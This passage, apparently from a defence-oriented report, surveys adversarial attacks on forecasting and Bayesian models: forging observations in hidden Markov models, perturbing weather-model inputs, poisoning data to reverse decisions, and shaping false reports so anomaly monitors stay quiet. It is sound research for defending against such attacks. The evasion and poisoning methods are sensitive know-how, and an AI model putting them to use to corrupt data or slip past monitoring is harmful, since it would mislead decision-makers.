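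The attacker can have several aims. In state attraction, the attacker raises the victim's belief in a chosen state at a chosen time. In state repulsion, the attacker lowers it, for instance to hide an aircraft's true position. Distribution disruption moves the probabilities of all the states as far as possible from what the true data would give, in whatever direction. Path attraction draws the decoded sequence towards one that the attacker has picked. For each aim, the attacker maximises

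E[ w₁ × gain from the victim's false belief − w₂ × number of altered observations ]

The second term covers the cost of the alterations, including the risk of discovery. E is an average over two uncertainties. The attacker has only grey-box knowledge of the model, meaning a probability distribution over its parameters. Each alteration can also fail, which leaves the true observation in the data. Caballero and colleagues tested a mild setting, in which alterations worked with probability 0.95 and the attacker's typical error about a parameter was at most half a percentage point. In their harsh setting, the figures were 0.75 and 5 percentage points.

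Finding the best attack takes a lot of computing. With six kinds of observation and a batch of five, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible altered batches. Monte Carlo enumeration draws many versions of the victim's model from the attacker's beliefs, tries every attack on each version, and keeps the attack with the best average result. This took 30 to 55 minutes on powerful machines. With 30 kinds of observation and a batch of 30, there are more than 10⁴⁴ possible altered batches, so Caballero and colleagues developed two other methods.

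Ranking and selection trains a neural network on the attacks tried so far and uses its predictions to choose the next one. Augmented probability simulation treats the attack as a random quantity and draws attacks in proportion to their value, so the best ones turn up most often. The better versions of both usually settled on good attacks within 20 minutes. A random form of enumeration that takes little computation did worse.

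In the small test, which had three states and five observations, one alteration was sometimes enough to change the victim's beliefs substantially. In the mild setting, the victim's belief in the attacker's preferred state rose from about 0 to 0.8 after one alteration, and its belief in a state the attacker wanted to hide fell from about 0.95 to 0.1.

The effect was so large because of the model's parameters. One kind of observation has a probability of 0.699 in state 1 and only 0.001 in state 2. Putting it in the middle of the batch, in place of one that almost never occurs in state 1, shifts the odds between the two states by a factor of about 140,000. Changing a report in the patrol example shifts the odds of a raid by a factor of 16. The most effective reports to forge are therefore those that nearly settle a question by themselves, which are also those a watch officer values most. A monitor,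 a test that raises an alarm when new data fit the model badly, might not catch the forgery on arrival, because after the first two observations the model gives the forged one a probability of 0.12, close to the 0.18 it gives the true one.

Most attacks on one or two observations had much less effect, and Caballero and colleagues call the effective ones "the exception, not the rule". Blindly altering many observations typically worked better, but the results varied widely.

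Larger tests, with 20 states and 20 observations, separately varied how often alterations worked and how certain the attacker was about the parameters. With one alteration, the attacker lowered the belief in a chosen state by 0.33 when alterations worked 95% of the time, and by about 0.27 when they worked 75% of the time. Making the attacker ten times less certain about the parameters hardly changed either figure, but it reduced the effect of distribution disruption by about a third.

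This suggests that keeping a model's parameters secret offers little protection against an attacker with a narrow aim. However, the test favoured the attacker, whose beliefs about the parameters were right on average. An attacker with mistaken beliefs about the centre's model would presumably do worse.

The models and observations in these tests were randomly generated. Caballero and colleagues also used an ordinary laptop to attack a model that labels the parts of speech in news text. In their best example, replacing "six" with "u.s." raised the model's probability that the word was a proper noun by 0.77. This example is weaker evidence than it looks because "u.s." is a proper noun, so the model labelled the altered text correctly.

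Later work has varied the attacker's knowledge and means. *Metaheuristics for White-box Path Attraction Attacks in Hidden Markov Models* (Koch, 2024) gives the attacker full knowledge of the model and compares three search methods for steering the decoded path. In preliminary results, some combinations of model and search method severely degraded the decoding.

*Privacy-Preserving Spectrum Data Obfuscation in Next-Generation Spectrum Coexistence Systems* (2026) treats deception as a way to protect privacy. One user of a shared radio band discloses a set of possible states that includes the true one, and another user runs a hidden Markov filter on these disclosures. The filter assumes that the other states in each set are chosen at random. With four possible states and sets of two, it gives each of the three sets that contain the true state a probability of 1/3. By choosing the other states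 deliberately, the first user can mislead the filter without forging a measurement. For defenders, *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) presents a model that limits how far outlying observations can move its estimates.

### Weather models and other learned forecasters

Air operations planners need weather forecasts to know whether cloud will hide a target, how strong the wind will be where aircraft refuel, and whether an airfield will be open when they return. Neural networks trained on past weather now rival or beat the older physics simulations, and they run far faster. Published attacks on these networks are more alarming than those on any other learned forecasters.

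*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a Google weather model. GenCast starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the last two states of the atmosphere, until it has a forecast for 12 hours ahead. It then uses this forecast as input for the next one, so an error in the starting data carries forward much as in an autoregressive model.

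The forecast starts from an estimate of the weather at each point on the model's grid. Measurements from weather stations and satellites rarely fall exactly on those points, so weather services make the estimate by blending these measurements with an earlier short-range forecast. The difference between that earlier forecast and the estimate is the background error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate already is. Imgrund and colleagues hid their changes within this uncertainty.

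Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model fully, which is realistic because GenCast's developers have released it. The attacker needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the forecast changes as each input changes. The gradient serves the same purpose as the table of effects for the two-weight model, but GenCast has over 5 million input values, and calculating the gradient through all its steps would take too much computing. Imgrund and colleagues therefore approximated it with two steps at a time and improved the attack over 50 rounds.

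Using data from 2022, researchers tried to make GenCast forecast extreme weather two days ahead in 100 densely populated places. They capped the increase in noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error.

| Forecast quantity | Increase in noise needed for a false extreme | Average change in the forecast at the cap | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
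| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Precipitation over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The chance of detection applies to an attack just strong enough to produce a false extreme. The test checked for extra variance in the data and had an unrealistic advantage because it was given the exact normal amount of error. It detected two earlier attack methods at least 95% of the time in five of six cases.

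The paper's experiments spread very small changes over all 65,160 grid points. Its abstract, however, describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. That comparison is an estimate based on about 100 satellites contributing to the data. Nobody tested it by altering one satellite's measurements and running them through the blending process.

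Imgrund and colleagues also hid real extreme weather from the forecast. They removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the region it hit, and moved the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. When they hid the European heat wave of 2006, the forecast temperature around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10°C. A duty forecaster would surely question that, though an attacker could aim for a more believable temperature.

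Such small changes can move a forecast because the attacker chooses the direction of each one. Suppose, as a simplification, that 5 million inputs each have the same small effect on a forecast. If their errors are random, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 2,200 times the effect of one error. If an attacker makes every error push the forecast the same way, the total is 5 million times the effect of one error.

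In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this contrast in another weather model, FourCastNet. Random noise in the starting data had barely moved its average forecast in earlier tests, but changes the researchers chose deliberately pulled its 24-hour forecast towards their target, the weather 120 hours ahead. That attack altered every variable across the globe, and they concede that a meteorologist could readily spot it. When they restricted the changes to temperature, or to South America, they could still alter the forecast substantially.

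An attacker can also alter a finished weather forecast. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) does this to make the software that reads the forecast draw a false cyclone track. Protecting the measurements is therefore not enough if someone can change the forecast before it reaches the centre's planners.

A real attack on GenCast would be harder than the experiment. Weather services issue new forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until someone acted on it. If the model were secret, the attacker would have to learn from its outputs. At one trial every 12 hours, 1,000 trials would take about 500 days. Access to the data may be the smaller obstacle. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that go into the blending process. Several countries, including China, operate these satellites, and an operator can alter its own satellite's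 data and still sign them correctly.

Imgrund and colleagues advise military users to rely only on trusted and carefully checked data sources, and they accept that this may make forecasts less accurate.

Attacks on other learned forecasters show that the effect also depends on which time steps are altered. *INTARG* (2026) increased a forecaster's error by up to 2.42 times while altering fewer than 10% of the time steps, choosing those where the model was confident and the expected error was largest. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), which covers large general-purpose forecasting models, found that the most recent inputs tend to be the most vulnerable, and these are the inputs a centre has the least time to check.

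Some of these results probably overstate the danger. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing attacks calculate a separate set of changes for each forecast, even though consecutive forecasts share most of their data. For example, the two o'clock reading goes into the forecasts made at two, three and four o'clock. If the sensor reports that reading only once, an attacker cannot give it a different false value for each forecast.

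### From gas prices to radar tracks

The attacks on forecasts that use gas prices, electricity demand, news text and weather data share a method that would also apply to radar data, different as those inputs are. The attacker works out how the forecast responds to each input, then concentrates a limited amount of alteration where the response is greatest. Limiting the size of individual errors therefore protects the forecast less than it seems to, because a small error in a sensitive input can change the forecast more than a large one elsewhere.

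It is unknown how far corrupted observations would move a military forecast. The experiments used civilian series, which arrive at regular intervals and have few gaps. Radar tracks start and stop, split and merge, and people in the track management cell correct them by hand. This could weaken an attack that depends on precise changes to known values, or it could give the attacker more ways to interfere, since a false track can also lead staff to delete a true one. The experiments also give the attacker access that a centre tries to deny an opponent, such as access to the complete data, the model itself or its forecasts.

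A useful test would insert false data where an opponent could, in the scene or at one sensor, and follow them through tracking, correlation and fusion to the forecast. The published experiments start after those steps, with a finished series or grid. They show how much false values can change a forecast once they reach that stage, but not how often they would reach it.

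## When a small change in data reverses a decision

Researchers usually judge an attack on a forecast by how far the forecast moves. An air operations centre has more reason to care whether the attack changes what its aircraft do, and even a badly wrong forecast can leave that unchanged. In the hourly version of the patrol example, one altered report cut the forecast probability of a raid from 0.75 to 0.16, and the patrol still took off. If the probability had started at 0.11, a drop of two percentage points would have kept the patrol on the ground. The experiments below all use civilian or simulated data.

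### The decision margin

A false report harms the centre only by changing what the centre does. A model like the one in the patrol example recommends the action with the highest expected utility, so an error in the forecast does no harm as long as the same action ranks first. If the error moves another action into first place, the centre loses the difference in value between the two, however small the error was. Forecast error is therefore the wrong measure of harm, because it does not reflect how close the decision was to switching.

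This argument holds for a single decision with known utilities. But an error can also stay in the model's estimates and affect a later decision, and officers use forecasts in ways that nobody has written down as utilities. A weather service doesn't know what its users will decide, so it has little choice but to judge its forecasts by their error.

The **decision margin** is the gap in expected utility between the chosen action and the next best. Suppose that two sensors report high activity and one reports low, and that the opponent changes one of the high reports to low:

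| | True reports | Altered reports |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a raid | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| Expected cost of launching | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of staying | 5 | 0.59 |
| Decision | launch | stay |
| Decision margin | 4 | 0.41 |

With three high reports, the same alteration lowers the probability by the same amount, from 0.94 to 0.50, but the patrol takes off either way.

The margin is also the expected loss from reversing the decision. Judged by the true reports, staying on the ground has an expected loss of 5 and launching has a loss of 1, so the opponent has inflicted an expected loss of 4. Reversing a decision with a narrow margin therefore does little expected harm. This is somewhat reassuring about random errors, but less so about an opponent, who knows whether a raid is coming and falsifies the report only when it is. Staying on the ground then results in the full loss of 10.

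### From a target posterior to a target action

Attacks on decisions grew out of posterior attraction attacks, in which the attacker chooses a target posterior and looks for the changes to the data that bring the victim's actual posterior closest to it. Carreau and colleagues, who developed the first of these attacks, measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

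One test used data from a randomised trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses. On the original data, the estimated effect of the loans on profits was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true effect with probability 0.95 under the model) included zero. After 20 deletions and duplications, affecting about 0.12% of the data, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, so it only just excluded zero. A policymaker who expands the programme whenever the interval lies above zero would now expand it.

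Having to specify a whole posterior can limit an attacker. The loan data contain one extreme outlier, and removing it alone would sharply raise the estimated effect. But an attack limited to one deletion removed a different business and moved the effect only to −3.67. Removing the outlier would also have changed the estimate of how much profits vary, which would have taken the whole posterior further from the target. The attack deleted the outlier only after the researchers set a much more extreme target.

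Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday (2026) extended the method to attackers who change the values of observations, for a family of models whose posteriors have exact formulas. Their attacker still needs a complete target posterior. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas removed this requirement in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*.

They keep the weights by which Carreau and colleagues delete or duplicate observations. They then ask how the posterior average of some quantity h changes when the weight of observation i changes slightly. The answer is a covariance:

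change in E[h] per unit of wᵢ = Cov( h, log P(observation i | unknowns) )

The covariance is taken over the values of the unknowns that the posterior still allows. It is positive if the observation is more probable where h is high. Such an observation raises h, so an attacker can lower h by deleting it.

For the patrol, let h be 1 if a raid is coming and 0 if not, so that its average is the probability of a raid. With two high reports and one low, the covariance is +0.35 for each high report and −0.35 for the low one. The formula therefore gives a drop in probability from 0.5 to about 0.15 if one high report is deleted, while the exact answer is 0.2. If both are deleted, it gives a probability below zero, while the exact answer is 0.059. The formula is accurate only for small changes in weight, so the better attacks recalculate it after each step.

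To target a decision, the attacker chooses h to be a difference in utility. For every action that competes with the one the attacker wants, there is one gap:

gap = EU(competing action) − EU(wanted action)

The victim takes the action the attacker wants exactly when every gap is negative, so the attacker can ignore everything else in the posterior. The patrol decision has one gap, which is 4 on the true reports and −0.41 after the alteration. If the centre could also put crews on alert in their cockpits, there would be three actions and two gaps.

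To allow for error, the attacker aims for a value slightly below zero, −γ, and looks for the weights that

minimise Σ (gap + γ)², subject to a limit on deletions and extra copies

If the sum falls below γ², every gap must be negative, and the attack has succeeded. The most effective searches start with fractional weights, adjust them repeatedly using the covariance formula, and then round them to whole numbers. They need only random draws from the posterior, which analysts can produce for most Bayesian models. The method also covers decisions about amounts, such as how much fuel to load, where the attacker makes expected utility peak at the amount they want.

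An attack with a narrower aim is stronger but easier to detect. In a simulated regression with 200 observations and two related predictors, Naveiro and colleagues tried to lower one coefficient from about 2 to 0 with 100 changes. An attack on that coefficient alone succeeded, but it also moved the second coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attack that also tried to keep the rest of the posterior unchanged lowered the first coefficient only to about 0.5 and left the second near −0.6. An analyst who knew the second coefficient's approximate value might therefore notice the more effective attack.

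### Twenty soil samples and seven homes

The first test on real data used the zinc content of 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the full data, frequently flooded sites had more zinc, by an estimated 0.42 standard deviations of the logarithm of zinc content (95% interval 0.18 to 0.66). A regulator might restrict building on flood-prone land because of this estimate, so Naveiro and colleagues imagined an attacker with an interest in development who could delete samples to change it.

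In one of the most effective runs, deleting 20 samples, or 13% of the data, reduced the effect to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. Anyone who knew how many samples there should be would notice that some were missing. The choice of samples mattered more than their number. When the researchers instead deleted the 20 samples that most clearly supported a flooding effect, the estimate stayed at 0.27 and the interval above zero. Only 8 of the samples deleted in the successful attack were among those 20. The other 12 mattered because of how flooding combined with location and the other measurements, which would be hard to spot by eye.

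The second test reversed a decision. It used measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, in 919 homes across the 85 counties of Minnesota. A regulator has to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs protection against radon before anyone has measured the level there. Protection costs 2,000. Naveiro and colleagues set the health cost of going without it at 700 for each picocurie of radon per litre of air, up to 50,000. On the full data, the expected health cost is about 2,188, which is 188 more than the cost of protection, so the regulator requires it.

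The attacker, perhaps a developer, could delete any homes from the data except those in Lake County. Deleting seven homes lowered the expected health cost to about 1,976 and reversed the decision, but deleting six did not reverse it. The forecast cost fell by less than 10%, a much smaller change than the one that made no difference in the hourly patrol example.

Homes elsewhere could affect Lake County because the model pools data across counties. It estimates each county's typical radon level partly from that county's own homes and partly from a trend shared by all counties, which relates radon to uranium in the soil. Pooling helps counties with few measurements, but it also means that two homes in Carver County, two in Marshall and one each in Cottonwood, McLeod and St. Louis can change the forecast for a home in another county.

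The deletions reduced the expected cost in two ways. They lowered the predicted radon level in Lake County, which by a simplified calculation accounts for about 173 of the reduction, and they lowered the model's estimate of how much individual homes vary, which accounts for about 46 more. Homes with very high radon contribute heavily to the average health cost, and the model predicts fewer of them when its estimate of variation is lower.

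An air operations centre could pool data in the same way, using busy radar sectors to help estimate the false alarm rate in a quiet one. An opponent could then influence a decision about the quiet sector by altering records from other sectors, and officers who checked only the local data would find nothing wrong. Estimating each sector separately would prevent this, but each estimate would then depend on fewer observations, so deleting a few from that sector could change it more. Naveiro and colleagues did not compare the two designs.

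The experiment used Lake County because its margin was narrow. It shows that seven deletions can be enough to reverse a decision, but not how many of the 85 counties an attacker could flip with so few. The regulator and the costs are also invented. Under those costs, the reversal costs the regulator an expected 188, less than a tenth of the price of protection.

### What the attacker has to know

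The attacker in these tests has white-box knowledge, including the prior, and also knows the victim's utilities when targeting a decision. An opponent of an air operations centre may find the utilities hardest to learn, because they include how much risk a commander will accept. However, watching when patrols take off would give the opponent some idea of the threshold for launching them.

An attacker does not always need to know the model's prior. Carreau and colleagues attacked a model of Boston house prices in which each extra room raised the price by an estimated 3.2 units. With 30 changes to a dataset of 404 records, an attacker who knew the prior lowered the estimate to 0.74. Attackers who assumed the wrong prior lowered it further, to 0.57 and 0.51.

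A high-confidence prior offered more protection, keeping the estimate at 1.38 or above. However, it was centred on 3.0, close to the value in the clean data, so the test measured the benefit of prior knowledge that happened to be correct. A mistaken prior held with the same confidence would reduce the influence of true reports just as much.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, varied the attacker's knowledge more systematically. Their attacker is a winery that misreports a wine's chemical measurements to raise its expected market value from 1.4 to 3. A small neural network predicts the wine's quality from 11 measurements. With the largest permitted changes, the winery reached its target whether or not it knew the network's structure. The other cases were harder:

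| What the winery knew | Typical distance from the target |
|---|---|
| The 7 most informative measurements | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least informative measurements | 1.36 |

The starting distance was about 1.6, so the winery in the last row achieved little. This suggests that hiding which inputs matter most is more useful to a centre than hiding the type of model. However, the result comes from only one small network, and the winery controlled its own inputs completely.

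An attacker who can only delete or copy observations is also limited by what the data already contain. In simulations by Carreau and colleagues with 100 observations and 10 changes, the attack had almost no effect when the data contained little noise. At the highest noise level, it reduced a slope from 0.3 to about 0.05, because noisy data include more extreme points that an attacker can remove or duplicate. By the same logic, an opponent could distort a cluttered radar picture more than a clean one.

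All these tests model the attacker's risk of discovery only as a limit on how much the data can change, whereas an attack that Naveiro designed in 2021 accounts for a monitor that could detect it. It is also unclear how well the results apply to a forecast that updates with each new report, because the models analyse a fixed set of records.

### Changing the uncertainty instead of the estimate

A decision can depend on a forecast's uncertainty as well as its best estimate. Suppose a centre expects 6 hostile aircraft, with a standard deviation of 2, and sends a second patrol if the probability of more than 10 exceeds 0.1. If the forecast follows a normal distribution, that probability is 0.02, so the centre does not send the patrol. If an opponent doubles the standard deviation, the probability rises to 0.16 and the centre sends it. An officer who looked only at the expected number of aircraft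 would see no change, because it is still 6.

Naveiro and colleagues tested such an attack on their simulated regression. With 100 changes, they raised the standard deviation of a coefficient from about 0.12 to about 0.5 and kept its average within about 0.15 of the original value, which was close to 2. They deliberately made a large number of changes, equal to half the size of the dataset, and few opponents could hide that many.

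Carreau and colleagues found it easier to increase the uncertainty of an estimate than to reduce it. In a dataset of 100 observations, 25 changes doubled the estimate's standard deviation. Reducing the standard deviation by a quarter took at least 35 changes, which also moved the estimate. The attack increased uncertainty mainly by deleting the points at the extremes, which carry the most information about a slope, and reduced it by duplicating them.

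Arce and colleagues found the same asymmetry in image recognition. Their network, trained on handwritten digits, normally has high confidence on digits and low confidence on letters. Small changes to the pixels easily lowered its confidence on digits. Raising its confidence on letters was harder, but the stronger attacks nearly erased the difference. The researchers then kept only the images with the highest confidence, as a cautious user might, and the network's accuracy on them fell sharply. A centre that sends only uncertain identifications to an analyst would be open to the same attack.

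Some models do not allow this kind of manipulation. In a multivariate Gaussian model, where all quantities jointly follow a normal distribution, the uncertainty about an unobserved quantity depends on which other quantities the sensors measured, but not on the values they reported. *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (2024) analyses an attacker who changes those values and balances the disruption against how plausible the false values look. Because the stated uncertainty stays fixed, the disruption depends only on how far the estimates move relative to it. The attack makes the estimates wrong without changing the stated uncertainty, which may be worse for an officer who relies on that uncertainty as a warning. Deleting reports would still change it, because the model would have fewer measurements.

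### Auditing a decision by deleting data

The centre can run the same calculation on its own data. For each recommendation, staff would work out the margin, search for the smallest set of reports whose removal or alteration would reverse it, and check those reports by hand before acting. The patrol example is small enough to audit completely:

| High reports out of three | Decision | Margin | Altered reports needed to reverse it | Deleted reports needed to reverse it |
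|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | launch | 8.4 | 2 | impossible |
| 2 | launch | 4.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | stay | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | stay | 0.96 | 2 | 3 |

The margin alone is a poor guide to how fragile a decision is. Altering one report reverses a decision with a margin of 4.0 but not one with a margin of 0.96. When all three reports are low, changing one raises the probability of a raid only from 0.004 to 0.059, which is still below the threshold of 0.1. An audit should therefore calculate both the margin and the number of reports that must change to reverse the decision. It should also consider each kind of tampering separately, since an opponent who can only delete reports cannot stop the patrol when all three are high.

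Larger datasets have too many combinations of observations to try them all. Broderick, Giordano and Meager had already developed a measure of how few observations an analyst must drop to change a conclusion, and Nguyen and co-authors adapted it to models that rely on random draws from the posterior. The method ranks all observations once by influence and removes the most influential. Naveiro and colleagues point out that the simplest version of their attack does essentially the same when it is limited to deletions and a single quantity.

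This quick method can give false reassurance because its ranking goes out of date as the first deletions change the posterior. On the soil data, it never brought the flooding effect down to zero, even with 40 deletions, while the better searches came close with 20. An audit can therefore show that a decision is fragile by finding a small set of decisive reports, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

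To run an audit, a centre would have to assign numerical losses to a missed raid and a wasted sortie, and an opponent may already have altered the data being audited. After the radon attack, the regulator has data on 912 homes and a recommendation to do nothing, with a margin of 24. An audit would flag that margin as narrow, but it would also flag many decisions based on unaltered data, and it could not recover the records of the seven missing homes. An attacker who expected an audit could also delete more records to widen the margin, at a greater risk that someone would notice the gaps.

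## Defences that need no model of the opponent

An audit can identify which reports a decision depends on, but not which of them are false. Two established statistical methods limit the harm from bad data without assuming who might be tampering with it or why. Monitors raise an alarm when new data fit the model badly, and robust filters limit the influence of any one observation. Both can be used against faults and random errors as well as attacks. The evidence on them comes from mathematical proofs, simulations and civilian data.

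### Testing the prediction errors

The Kalman filter estimates something that keeps changing, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. It does for continuous quantities what the hourly update in the patrol example does for two states. Before each report it predicts the value, and afterwards it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, called the gain:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (report − prediction)

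gain = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of sensor error)

Suppose the filter predicts that an aircraft is 100 km away, with a variance of 1, and the radar's errors also have a variance of 1. The gain is 0.5, so a report of 102 km moves the estimate to 101 km. The correction reduces the variance to 0.5. If the aircraft's unpredictable movements add 0.5 to the variance before the next report, the gain stays at 0.5.

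When the model is right, the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a known variance, here 2 km². The usual test squares each error, divides it by this variance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 6.63, which corresponds to an error of 3.6 km, gives false alarms on 1% of reports. If the radar reports every ten seconds, that is 86 false alarms a day for a single track. To reduce this to about one a week, the centre would have to ignore errors of up to 6.1 km.

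The simulations in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) also needed a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare, and the detection rate depended on careful tuning. Tuning is difficult because engineers rarely have enough examples of attacks to estimate how many a monitor misses, although they can measure its false alarms on clean data (*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, 2026).

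A test of single reports can also overlook a run of moderately odd ones. In 1986 the statistician Mike West proposed a monitor that accumulates evidence, and West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, extended it to a wide class of forecasting models. It compares the probability that the current model gave to the latest observation with the probability under an alternative model:

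Hₜ = P(observation t | current model) / P(observation t | alternative model)

This ratio is a Bayes factor, and a value below 1 favours the alternative. The monitor then looks for the run of recent observations that fits the current model worst, by multiplying their ratios. One line of arithmetic per observation is enough:

Vₜ = Hₜ × min(1, Vₜ₋₁)

It raises an alarm when V falls below a threshold. Because of the minimum, a long record of good forecasts can't offset a new run of bad ones.

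For the radar track, suppose that the alternative model predicts errors with twice the standard deviation, and that the threshold is 0.1. If every report has the same prediction error, the monitor behaves as follows:

| Prediction error | H | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.66 | never |
| 2 km | 0.94 | after 41 reports |
| 3 km | 0.37 | after 3 reports |
| 4 km | 0.0996 | after 1 report |

An opponent who keeps each false report 1.9 km ahead of the prediction never sets off this monitor, and each report moves the track by 0.95 km. The monitor would detect this attack if its alternative model included shifts. A healthy filter's errors fall on both sides of zero, so twenty errors of 1.9 km in the same direction are strong evidence of a shift.

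The method is practical on large streams of data. *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data* (Chen, Irie and colleagues, 2016) applied it to half-minute counts of visitors moving among 22 sections of the Fox News website, and *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models* (Billio, Casarin and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of monitoring to large multidimensional datasets. In the Fox News system, an alarm also makes the model adapt faster to the next few observations. This is sensible after a real change in traffic, but an opponent who can tolerate one alarm could use it to make the model accept a false level sooner, unless someone investigates first.

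### An attack built around the monitor

The attackers described so far mostly try to stay hidden by limiting the size or number of their changes. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, showed that small changes are not necessarily inconspicuous ones. The attacker again wants the victim to choose a particular action, and there are two ways to go about it. One is to look for the smallest changes that succeed:

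minimise size(altered data − true data), subject to EU(wanted action) > EU(any other action)

The other is to keep West's monitor as quiet as possible:

maximise the lowest V during the attack, subject to the same condition

Exact solutions are infeasible, so Naveiro used simulated annealing on the second problem. This search starts from any successful attack and tries random variations. It keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse attack, though less often as the search goes on.

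In one test, a supermarket has 70 days of sales records for a product and must order stock for a coming weekend, from Friday to Sunday. Its model includes a trend and a weekly pattern. If it orders too little it loses sales, and if it orders too much it has to resell the surplus at a different price. On the true records the best order was 136 units. The attacker could falsify the last three weeks of sales and wanted an order of 116 or less. (Naveiro describes this as a cut of 20%, but it is 20 units, or about 15%.)

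Both attacks reduced the order to 116. The attack with the smallest changes set off the monitor. The attack designed to evade the monitor kept V close to its normal level by lowering the recorded sales gradually over three weekends, which let the model adapt to weak demand.

Naveiro also tested the second attack on a company deciding whether to buy an advertisement on a web page. The advertisement cost 100 and earned 0.95 per viewer, so it was worth buying only if the forecast exceeded about 105 visitors. The forecast from the true data was about 80. An insider who added a few fake visits over 20 time steps pushed the forecast above 105 without triggering the monitor.

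These are single demonstrations, and their assumptions favour the attacker. Naveiro's attacker knows the model, the utilities and the monitor. Both Naveiro's and Alfeld's attackers see all the true data before choosing any changes.

The contrast between the two attacks would survive a weaker attacker, though, because it comes from the way a forecast learns. Suppose that a centre counts 100 flights near a border every weekend, with a standard deviation of 10 for its prediction errors. It forecasts the next weekend by moving its previous forecast halfway towards the latest count. An opponent wants to lower the forecast from 100 to 79 by falsifying three weekends:

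| Attack | Recorded flights | Prediction errors | Size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large change | 100, 100, 58 | 0, 0, −42 | 42.0 |
| Smallest changes | 92, 84, 68 | −8, −12, −22 | 36.7 |
| Smallest prediction errors | 86, 79, 72 | −14, −14, −14 | 37.7 |

The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. It measures the distance from the true counts, which the centre does not have. The monitor can only measure the distance from the forecast, and each false count moves the forecast closer to the next false count. The last attack is slightly larger than the attack with the smallest changes, but it keeps every forecast error to 1.4 standard deviations, while the other reaches 2.2.

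The errors add up to −42 in every row, because the forecast always moves by half the error. A monitor that tracks this signed total would therefore give the same result for all three attacks, so an opponent would gain nothing by rearranging the changes. Three random errors typically total about 17 in either direction, so −42 stands out. Twelve random errors typically total about 35, so the same attack spread over twelve weekends would look unremarkable.

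### How much a hidden attack can achieve

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) gives limits on detection that hold whatever test the defender uses. It calls an attack strictly stealthy if no test can detect it better than a random guess, and grades other attacks by a number ε. If a monitor has to catch the attack with some fixed high probability, its false alarm probability after k reports can shrink no faster than about e^(−εk), so a small ε means that the defender needs a lot of data.

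For a system with one sensor output, Bai and colleagues proved that the attack can increase the mean squared prediction error by at most δ − 1 times the normal variance of the prediction errors, where δ is the larger solution of

δ = 2ε + 1 + log δ

If we ignore constant factors, the trade-off looks like this:

| ε | Reports before false alarms can fall to 1% | Largest increase in squared error, relative to normal variance |
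|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |

A strictly stealthy attacker does no damage, and one who wants to stay hidden for hundreds of reports can do only a little.

The theorem covers attacks on control signals, such as steering commands to a drone, and assumes that the sensors still measure correctly. It does not cover an opponent who replaces the sensor reports, which gives far more freedom. In principle, the false reports could describe an imaginary aircraft that moves just as the filter's model assumes. The prediction errors would then look normal, however far away the real aircraft was. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) calls a filter insecure if an attack can make its estimation error grow without limit while the prediction errors keep their normal statistics. No test of that feed alone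 could expose such an attack, though a comparison with another sensor might.

Under Bai's definition of stealth, evidence of an attack can grow a little with each report, so a patient defender may eventually detect it. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) uses a stricter definition, in which the evidence stays below a fixed level however long the attack lasts. It finds that attackers can meet this definition against a large class of systems.

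In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) asked how long a defender would take to detect such an adversary. They analysed CuSum, a monitor that adds up the evidence for a change, measured as log-likelihood ratios, and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. For a given rate of false alarms, no other monitor has a shorter worst-case detection delay. The work is purely mathematical, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory partly funded it.

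CuSum's detection delay for a change of fixed size grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. If it gives one false alarm per 10,000 reports on average, and the opponent shifts every report by one standard deviation, detection takes roughly 18 reports. But an opponent who knows the false alarm rate can choose a smaller shift. Ramtin and colleagues proved that if the shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√(time between false alarms), the delay grows in proportion to that time. At the same false alarm rate, their formula gives a delay of about 5,600 reports for a shift of 0.01 standard deviations. A false alarm is quite likely within that many reports, so an alarm is little evidence of an attack. This holds even though the theorem assumes a monitor tuned to the exact shift.

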